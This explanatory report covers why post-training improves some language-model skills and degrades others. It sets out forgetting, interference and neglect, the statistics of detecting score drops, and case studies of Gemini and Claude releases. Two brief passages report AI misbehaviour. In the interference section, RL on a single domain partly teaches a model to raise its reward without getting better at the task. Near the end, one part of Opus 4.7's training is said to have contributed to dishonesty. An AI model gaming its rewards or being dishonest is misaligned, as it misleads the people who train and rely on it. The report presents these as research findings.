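# Generalist and specialist language models: why post-training improves some skills and worsens others

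## What do post-training, generalist and specialist mean?

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, a reasoner that works through mathematics, or an agent that operates software. A generalist is a single model meant for many of these purposes, and a specialist is tuned mainly for one domain, such as programming. Improving one skill in post-training sometimes worsens another. A regression is a measurable drop in a skill from one version of a model to the next.

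A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability that a language model gives a particular answer depends on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats every post-training method as a way of changing which answers are probable. The methods differ in where the training text comes from and how they determine which answers are better.

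### The stages of training

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in 2026, got its abilities from four kinds of training, each described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is useful for seeing how much data such training involves. It lists the datasets used for Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and gives test scores after each stage.

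In pretraining, DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 33 trillion tokens. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and many facts but does not behave like an assistant. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) needed rules for cutting off base models' output during testing, because the models sometimes answered a question and then wrote the next one. Pretraining takes most of the computing. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with about 47 for pretraining and its follow-up phases and about 9 for post-training.

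Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, but the text consists of prompts paired with example answers, written by people or by other models. Training makes each token of an example answer more probable. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.25 million examples, including about 957,000 in mathematics and science and 669,000 in programming. SFT can introduce behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce by itself, but it depends on the examples being better than what the model already does. Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT of a 7-billion-parameter test version on answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, and its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They then paired the same answers with worse ones from a much smaller model and trained the test version to favour the better answer in each pair. This method, called direct preference optimisation,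 raised the average to 72.9. Training of the finished Olmo 3 also used this method, with 200,000 pairs.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does away with example answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a scorer marks them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DeepSeek and the Olmo team both use group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer with the others in its group. In Olmo 3's variant, the advantage A of an answer is its reward r minus the average reward of the group:

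Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Each answer's advantage is its score minus that average, which is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

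A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute. For Olmo 3, one program checks whether a final mathematical answer equals the reference answer, another runs the model's code against test cases, and a third checks whether a reply follows the constraints in the prompt. Conversational replies can't be checked this way, so a second language model scores them from 0 to 1. DeepSeek also uses rules and test cases where it can. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also scores answers against written rubrics.

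Olmo 3's RL stage used about 105,000 prompts. The table shows how the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model changed during post-training. The last column is a later release, trained by continuing the same RL run for about three times as many steps.

| Test | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
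| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

RL nearly doubled the score for following precise instructions. Over the same steps, the chat score fell by 9.5 points, losing all of its gain from preference tuning, and factual recall fell below its level after SFT. Repeated runs of the chat test typically vary by a little over one point. About a fifth of the RL prompts were general chat, so the chat score did not fall simply because RL training left chat out.

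Distillation, the last of DeepSeek's stages, trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work, instruction following and other domains, each with its own SFT and RL. More than ten of these then served as teachers for one student, the model it released to the public. The student generates an answer, the teacher for that domain computes probabilities for the next token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

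This kind of distillation is on-policy because the student practises on its own text. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just produced, as in RL, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere, as in SFT. Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, compares these methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like a beginner playing whole games without a coach. The result reflects the beginner's own play, but it comes only once per game and doesn't show which move was the mistake. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a beginner seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade every move in the beginner's own games.

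### One set of weights for every skill

A language model uses the same numbers, called weights, for all its skills, rather than setting some aside for French and others for algebra. Adjusting the weights to improve its Python can therefore also change how it writes a condolence letter.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing rule picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 384 experts and applies six of them, plus one more that every token passes through. This saves computation, but it doesn't divide the model by subject, as the name might suggest. In the first three of these layers, a fixed formula picks experts using only the token's identity number, so the topic of the conversation has no effect. The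 model selects experts separately for every token at every layer, and the rest of the network, such as the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, is the same for all text.

*DeepSeek-V4* also uses "expert" for the separately trained mathematics and coding models that act as teachers. Each of these is a complete model with its own full set of weights. In this report, they are always "specialists", and "experts" are only the sub-networks inside one model.

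Since tuning for one skill can shift the model's behaviour everywhere, it helps to have a measure of the shift. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. Take a base model that continues "Tomorrow will be" with "sunny" half the time and "rainy" half the time, and a tuned version that prefers "sunny" by 90% to 10%. For each word, multiply the tuned model's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then add the results:

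KL(tuned ‖ base) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

If tuning had moved the split only to 60% and 40%, the divergence would be about 0.02, and for two identical models it is 0. Weighting by the base model's probabilities instead of the tuned model's gives about 0.51 in the earlier example. On-policy distillation weights by the student's own probabilities, which practitioners call reverse KL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the divergence between a tuned model and its base, measured on the new task, determines how much the tuned model forgets of its earlier skills.

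### From generalist to specialist

Generalist and specialist are the ends of a scale, and models from one project can fall at different points on it. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses five specialists trained from one general model for text and images. Three of them, for science problems, questions about pictures and tasks in physical surroundings, had SFT and RL only in their own domain. The other two, which read text in images and operate graphical interfaces, had SFT in many domains and RL in their own. Each of the five leads in its own domain and trails elsewhere, but the two with broader SFT are the strongest overall. General-purpose models can also favor some skills over others. For example, the Olmo team made two versions of one base model, one that reasons at length and another that gives short replies and calls tools.

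Some specialist models are released as products. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math began as general base models and then had further pretraining on large collections of code or mathematics. Users can ask a released model anything, and questions outside its specialty can show how narrow it is. Harmon and colleagues describe a coding model that, when asked who was president of the United States, may reply and then start writing code.

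Other specialists are trained only to teach another model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers trained twelve specialists, including one for coding and one for office work, and then combined them into the single model they released, which has about 250 billion parameters. Regressions that would be unacceptable in a product can be tolerable in a teacher. If the student learns from the coding teacher only on coding prompts, it matters little that the teacher has become bad at conversation.

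### Three causes of a regression

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill because later training changed the weights it relied on. For example, a model that writes good business letters in Portuguese might start making grammatical mistakes in them after another month of training on only Python. Thinking Machines measured forgetting in Qwen3-8B, a small assistant model. After further training on internal company documents alone, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of instruction-following fell from 85% to 45%.

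The remedies for forgetting protect or restore abilities the model already had. When ordinary chat made up 30% of the training text, the instruction-following score fell only to 79%. Distillation from the earlier version of the same model then raised it to 83%, with company knowledge at 41%. This was one small model and one test of the old skill, but the recovery fits a caution from Harmon and colleagues that when a model answers a question correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, the knowledge may be harder to bring out rather than gone.

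Interference is a conflict between skills trained in the same run that leaves each weaker than if it were trained alone. Suppose a single run rewards long, careful working on mathematics problems and brief replies to customers. The model learns to give answers of middling length, and it scores lower on both tasks than models trained on each one separately. Returning to an earlier version of the model would not help, because that version had neither skill. The developer has to change the proportion of each task in the training mixture, make the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart, or train the skills separately and combine them later.

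Interference is harder to establish than the example suggests. Ettinger and colleagues compared RL on single domains with RL on their full mixture. The mixed run earned lower rewards in each domain during training, but did as well as the single-domain runs or better on the final tests. They attribute this to a model trained on one domain partly learning to raise its score without improving at the task. RL on instruction-following alone raised that skill but lowered chat scores, while the mixture kept both high. Rewards during training are therefore poor evidence of interference, which has to be measured on separate tests.

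Neglect is when a skill falls behind because little data, compute or staff time went into it. For example, a company might build its next model from a new base and put nearly all its effort into coding. Nobody updates the old poetry examples or checks the poems, and the new model writes worse poetry than its predecessor. Later training did not overwrite the better skill, because the new model never had it, and poetry did not conflict with coding. OpenAI admitted to a lapse of this sort in GPT-5.2's writing. The remedy is to put more data, compute or staff time into the skill, which depends on the company's priorities as much as on technique.

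Users can't tell the three causes apart because they see only that the new version is worse, but a developer can separate them by experiment. If the model had the skill earlier in training and then lost it, forgetting is the likely cause. If a model trained only on that skill's data does clearly better on separate tests than one trained on the same data mixed with data for other skills, the skills interfere. If adding data restores the skill without making the others worse, the developer had neglected it. A wrong diagnosis wastes effort. For example, keeping a new model close to its starting point can reduce forgetting, but it won't improve the model's poetry if the starting model couldn't write poetry either.

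## How can one tell that a skill has got worse?

A test score is an average, so it can rise even when a model loses answers it used to get right. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after further training it gets 100 new ones right but 80 of the original 700 wrong. Its score rises by 2 percentage points, from 70% to 72%, even though it has lost 11.4% of its earlier correct answers. The gains elsewhere don't help someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

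### Counting losses question by question

Harmon and colleagues compare the two versions of a model question by question. They calculate the share of all answers that change from right to wrong and the share that change from wrong to right. In the example, the losses are 8% and the gains are 10%. They call the share of losses forgetting, although this figure alone doesn't show what caused a loss.

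On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are luck. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show losses of 25%, because the first is right half the time and the second is wrong half the time. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. With four options, every three wrong guesses imply about one lucky one, so a model that gets 30% of the questions wrong has probably guessed another 10% correctly. Luck produces a loss when a lucky answer before training meets a wrong answer after it:

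losses from luck = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

For the example, this gives 0.30 / 3 × 0.28, or 2.8%. Subtracting this from both the losses and the gains leaves 5.2% of the questions lost and 7.2% gained. The model truly knew about 60% of the answers at the start, so it has lost about 8.7% of its knowledge, less than the uncorrected 11.4%.

The study compares models before and after a stage of training. It covers nearly 30 such pairs, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and uses 12 public tests with about 100 subdivisions. The table gives a selection of the results, with both figures corrected for chance.

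| Training | Model | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
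| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The models trained on one subject generally lost more than they gained, while those with broader training gained more than they lost. But these released models differ in many ways at once, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explains the results for large reasoning datasets. The totals also cover very different subjects. In mathematics, QwQ lost 1.5% and gained 22.5%, while in the group labelled "culture" it lost 15.7% and gained 2.9%. That group contains only two tasks, one about sport and one about film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

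Some of the largest losses are partly due to format. When the options were numbers, the code-reasoning models sometimes wrote the number instead of the letter beside it, or put the answer inside Python code. The grading program could then miss a correct answer. Harmon and colleagues saw the same effect in models pretrained further on code. These models seemed to have forgotten a lot when tested with a chat-style prompt, but most of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

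The correction for luck also leaves out a source of change. The models in this study picked their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would answer some questions differently on a second run. INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of the size of this effect, because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed it, and it lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. The effect is probably larger for smaller models, which are less sure of their answers.

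### Ability, default behaviour and format

A model that knows an answer but writes it in the wrong form needs a different repair from one that no longer knows it. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, built a set of tests that separates the two. It draws on 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups:

- what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and working in other languages
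- what it does by default, such as how readily it refuses, how much it writes and how it lays out an answer
- how reliably it carries out instructions, such as producing valid structured data, calling tools, citing sources and keeping to earlier requests in a conversation

CapTrack includes school mathematics problems in their ordinary form and again with an instruction to answer in a fixed data format. If the model still solves the ordinary problems but its structured answers no longer parse, it can still do the mathematics but has lost the ability to produce the format reliably.

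Thede and colleagues took seven assistant models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical material. They report each result as a percentage change from the model's score before this training, so a fall from 70 to 63 counts as −10%. They wanted more than the usual tests because those can miss a decline. After legal training, for example, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction-following, but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages.

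SFT reduced performance the most, while preference tuning, again by direct preference optimisation, reduced it much less. In the main experiments SFT also used a learning rate five times as high, which means larger adjustments to the weights and could have explained the difference. Thede and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same learning rate, number of examples and mix of subjects. Preference tuning still reduced performance by only about 2.7% on average, while SFT reduced it by up to 12.7%. RL on legal tasks, tried on three mid-sized models with a learned reward, reduced performance by about 4%, though the Llama model got worse by more than that on instructions and formats.

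Although SFT caused larger losses, it did not reliably improve legal skill more than preference tuning did. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, preference tuning gave the better result for five of the seven models. The medical results were more mixed, with SFT doing better for all seven models on a test of causal claims in biomedical texts.

The model families reacted very differently to the same legal SFT, as these percentage changes show.

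| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Covering the expected content | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

Qwen looks stable here, but both Qwen and Llama lost much of their performance in other languages, while Gemma's hardly changed. Llama had the worst multilingual result, at −29.4%.

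A negative number in CapTrack doesn't always mean a lost skill. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers with no emojis, and Thede and colleagues leave it to the model's users to judge whether such changes are losses. One of the largest drops is especially hard to interpret. They cut the question off the end of a long prompt and measured how often the model still tried to respond instead of refusing. Gemma's rate fell by 54.9% after SFT. Refusing a prompt that contains no question may be unhelpful, but it is little evidence that the model has forgotten something.

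Size had no consistent effect, except that smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources. Harmon and colleagues, however, found that larger models tend to lose less, though the effect varied. Losses fell from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion among instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models, but only from 8.5% to 6.7% among the general Qwen2.5 models.

Thede and colleagues also tested several remedies. They tried preference tuning after SFT on all seven models, and the others only on the mid-sized ones:

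- **General training data.** Replacing the legal data with a general instruction dataset helped some abilities and hurt others. Removing the general half of the legal SFT mixture also had mixed effects.
- **Weight merging.** Averaging the tuned weights with the original ones reduced the losses, but it also reduced the gain in legal skill.
- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA).** This method trains a small set of added weights in place of the full model. It showed the same trade-off: the fewer weights it trained, the less the model lost and the less it learned.
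- **Preference tuning after SFT.** This recovered much of the damage in some areas. Llama's loss on instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of expected content ended 4.8% above the original model's.

The result for general data seems to conflict with the Thinking Machines experiment, in which mixing in ordinary chat preserved most of a model's instruction-following. But that experiment measured only one old skill in one model, and its chat data closely matched that skill. CapTrack measures many skills, and a general dataset is unlikely to match them all. Merging was even less dependable in Harmon and colleagues' tests. Adding even a small share of the original weights to OpenThinker3 made the merged model repeat words and often fail to give an answer.

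### How large must a drop be?

A model's score can change even when its skill hasn't. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this noise. The first is the choice of questions, since another 1,000 questions of the same kind might happen to be easier. The second is the randomness in the model's answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the second but not the first.

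The usual measure of noise is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 70% score on 1,000 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 points. If the old and new models had answered different sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.0 points. By convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 4 points. If the model's skill had not changed, a difference that large would appear only 5% of the time.

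When both models answer the same questions, a smaller difference is enough, because an unusually easy or hard set affects both. The calculation then uses the changes on individual questions. In the example, 18% of the answers changed and the net change was 2%:

standard error = √((0.18 − 0.02²) / 1,000) ≈ 1.34 points

The difference now has to exceed about 2.6 points, so the rise from 700 to 720 doesn't count as an improvement. A fall from 720 to 700 with the same number of changed answers wouldn't count as a regression either.

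This calculation needs the result for every question, which developers often don't publish. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score, so the latter can serve as an estimate. The table applies this rule to a model that scores about 70% and answers each question once.

| Number of questions | Smallest drop that counts |
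|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points |

Having a model answer each problem many times can lower these thresholds. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 8 points with one answer per problem and at 2 to 4 points with many.

A test also has to be large enough to catch a real drop. If a skill has fallen by exactly the threshold in the table, noise will push the measured drop below it about half the time. In Miller's example, each question is scored by the probability that the model gives to the right answer, which removes the randomness in the answers. Even then, catching a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions.

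A test gives less information when its questions are related. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages. A model that fails a problem in German will often fail it in French too, so the 2,500 questions give less information than 2,500 unrelated ones would. Allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

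CapTrack's "minor" losses run from 1% to 5%. For a model that scores 70% on a 500-question test, the 4-point threshold is a relative drop of 5.7%, so a minor loss on one such test could easily be noise. Averages over many tests and models are more reliable, and most of the double-digit losses are well outside the range of noise. Even if nothing had changed, two or three of CapTrack's 52 measures would be expected to show a gain or loss that is significant at the 5% level.

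Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, give noisy scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores still varied when the model always chose its most probable token.

### When the model itself has not changed

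Users meet a model through a product, which adds its own instructions, tools and settings. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers, from high to medium. This cut long delays but also made the answers somewhat worse.
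- On 26 March, it introduced a bug in the software that stores conversations. After a session had been idle for an hour, the software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. The model then repeated itself and seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final replies under 100 words unless a task needed more, and text between tool calls under 25. Coding quality fell.

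None of these was a post-training regression, so retraining the model would not have fixed them. Because the changes reached different users at different times, they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the length limits, but a broader set of tests later found that they caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. A drop of that size is easy to miss on a test with a few hundred questions. As Anthropic notes in its advice on evaluating agents, teams with no automated tests are worse off because they have to wait for complaints and then try to reproduce the problems by hand.

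The computers that run a test can also change the result. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on the command line, with six different allocations of computing resources. Agents scored 6 points higher with the most generous allocation than with the tightest. Some extra capacity mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's skill, while larger amounts let agents solve tasks they could not otherwise finish. The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another software-repair test, are broken.

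To find out whether training caused a drop, a developer therefore has to run the old and new weights with the same prompts, tools, reasoning effort and hardware. Comparing the old model with itself also helps, because any difference between two samples from one model must come from the measurement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. It also cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines underestimate standard errors by 40 to 60%. If that held for the 1,000-question test above, the threshold would be between about 5 and 7 points instead of 2.8.

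Failing to find a drop is also weak evidence that a skill has held up if the test is small or noisy, because such a test will miss most real drops. A developer who wants to show that a skill has held up can decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, say 2 points, and check whether the data rule out anything worse. In the opening example, the average score changed by +2 points, give or take 2.6, so the true change probably lies between −0.6 and +4.6. That rules out an average loss of 2 points, but it doesn't show which of the 80 lost answers are lasting losses. To find out, the developer would have to ask both versions those questions several more times.

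## Which released models have got worse at something?

The clearest case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google's own tests, a May 2025 update made it better at programming and slightly worse at almost everything else. Other companies also report lower scores for some newer models, but many of these drops are small enough to be noise or may come from a change in how the company ran the test. The best-known complaint, about how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes, is based on users' reports and an admission by the company's chief executive, not on a test score.

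### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and an updated version on 6 May. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives scores for both. Google ran both versions through the same interface with the same default settings, and averaged several runs on the smaller tests.

| Test | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 70.4 | 75.6 | +5.2 |
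| Aider Polyglot (editing code, whole files) | 74.0 | 76.5 | +2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 63.8 | 63.2 | −0.6 |
| Vibe-Eval (understanding images) | 69.4 | 65.6 | −3.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.7 | 83.0 | −3.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 52.9 | 50.8 | −2.1 |
| MMMU (reasoning about images) | 81.7 | 79.6 | −2.1 |
| MRCR (retrieval from long texts) | 94.5 | 93.0 | −1.5 |
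| Global MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages) | 89.8 | 88.6 | −1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.0 | 83.0 | −1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.8 | 17.8 | −1.0 |

Most of these drops would mean little on their own. AIME has 30 problems, so a fall of 3.7 points is about one problem. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so with one answer per question, a drop would have to reach about 5 points to be meaningful. The 2.1-point drop on SimpleQA is meaningful because the test has more than 4,000 questions, which lowers the threshold to about 1.5 points.

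The pattern across the table is stronger evidence than any single row. If the update had not affected other skills, each of the eight scores outside programming would have been about as likely to rise as to fall, and all eight would have fallen by chance about once in 256 times. Google said that the two versions performed similarly in general and that the newer one was significantly better at code. That fairly describes the size of the changes, but it leaves out that the small ones nearly all went in the same direction. In Google's safety tests, which are not in this table, the May version followed instructions better than the March one.

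Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, also found that the May update did worse on some of its tests. The company's *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025) adds that a June update fixed those regressions and improved on the March version. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) told developers that the June version was better at coding, science, reasoning and understanding images, and that Google had also improved its creative writing after feedback on earlier releases. According to R&D World, the June version scored 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, above both earlier versions.

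Outsiders can't tell what caused the losses. If Google trained the March weights further on code, the losses came from forgetting. If it repeated post-training from an earlier point with more code in the mixture, they came from interference, or from neglect of whatever the extra code displaced. Google's model card gives a single description of the training data for both versions, so it doesn't show which happened. The June version shows that this model could improve at programming without getting worse at other skills.

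### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.6. It was much better at programming and reading images, but its scores on some other tests fell, one by more than half. The figures below come from Anthropic's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, as summarised in longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
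|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 53.4 | 64.3 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 69.0 | 79.5 |
| MRCR, 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (research in many steps) | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 93.0 | 92.0 |

MRCR tests whether a model can find one of several nearly identical requests in a very long conversation and reproduce the answer to it, such as the third poem about the same animal. This version uses eight such requests. A drop of 33 or 46 points is too large to be noise.

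It would be natural to conclude that Opus 4.7 had become bad at long texts, but a second test points the other way. In GraphWalks, the text is a network of links between meaningless codes. The model either has to trace the links outwards from one code or find the codes that link to it. Anthropic published these results with the next model, Opus 4.8:

| GraphWalks task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
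|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing links, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| Tracing links, 1 million tokens | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| Finding parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Finding parents, 1 million tokens | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on three of the four tasks, twice by a wide margin. It therefore lost something narrower than the ability to use a long text, perhaps the ability to tell similar passages apart. The reasoning settings may also have contributed, because users could give Opus 4.6 a large fixed budget for reasoning, while Opus 4.7 adjusts the amount itself. If it reasoned less on MRCR, that change explains some of the drop. Without a comparison at equal amounts of reasoning, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether forgetting, interference or neglect was involved.

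The smaller drops are less certain. When Anthropic reran DeepSearchQA for the release of Opus 4.8, it turned off a feature that summarises earlier work when the model's context fills up. Opus 4.6 then scored 88.7% and Opus 4.7 89.4%, so the apparent regression disappeared. The BrowseComp drop is too large for the choice of questions to explain. When Anthropic later blocked more web pages that might contain the answers to that test, Opus 4.7's score rose only from 79.3% to 79.8%.

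Changes in how a test is run can also hide a regression or exaggerate a gain. OSWorld-Verified measures how well a model operates a computer through its screen. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Opus 4.7 at 78.0% at release. The Opus 4.8 system card lists the same model at 82.8%, because Anthropic had fixed a bug in its zoom tool and let the model write more at each turn. This increase, with no change to the weights, was nearly as large as the gain from Opus 4.6 to 4.7.

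One flat score may have been intentional. On CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software vulnerabilities, LLM Stats lists 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 73.1% for Opus 4.7. The 0.7-point difference is well within noise, but it is surprising that the score didn't rise when other programming scores rose so much. During Opus 4.7's training, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks while keeping its other skills. If that held the score down, the cause was a deliberate choice by the developer rather than any of the three causes in this report.

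Anthropic warned in the same announcement that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, so prompts written for those models can give unexpected results. A user with an old prompt may get worse answers even though the model has become better at following instructions. This is one reason complaints that a model "got dumber" are weak evidence. Another is that the product around a model can change while the weights stay the same, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Complaints are still a good reason to run a test, which may confirm them.

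### More recent models

A newer model can improve almost everywhere. In the main table of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the model does better than Opus 4.7 in 19 of the 20 rows that compare them. The exception is GPQA Diamond, where the score fell from 94.2% to 93.6%. That is a difference of about one question out of 198, which is too small to be evidence of a regression.

A weakness of such tables is that the developer chooses the rows. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on both MRCR and GraphWalks, but the long-context results for Opus 4.8 cover only GraphWalks. They show large gains, but not whether Opus 4.8 recovered what Opus 4.7 had lost on MRCR. Even if there may be good reasons to retire a test, a reader who compares only the rows that two releases share will miss any regression on a dropped test.

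One part of Opus 4.7's training was meant to teach business skills and to make the model harder for hostile agents to manipulate. Anthropic found that it had also contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out when training Opus 4.8. This could have been forgetting, if the model was more honest before that part of the training began, or a conflict with other training in the same run. Neglect doesn't fit, because the harm came from training the model did receive.

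Claude Opus 5.5, a later model in the series, is harder to compare with its predecessors. Anthropic tested it with the safeguards that customers get. When these intervened, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks, while Opus 5 completed tasks in biology and in the development of advanced language models. Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores. On AutomationBench, which the software company Zapier ran without substitute models, every intervention counted as a failure. A biologist who gets an older model's answer receives a worse service, but that doesn't show that training made the newer model worse at biology. Scores also vary by chance. Opus 5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a drop of less than about 5 points would be weak evidence of a decline.

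There is less evidence on whether Google's current models have got worse at anything. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall index and cost about 17% less per task. The index is an average, so Neon could still have scored lower on individual tests.

GPT-6 Astra's headline results are evidence against a general trade-off among technical skills. The Next Web (2026) reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 99.9%, up from 7.8%. OpenAI selected these results, and none of the tests measures prose quality.

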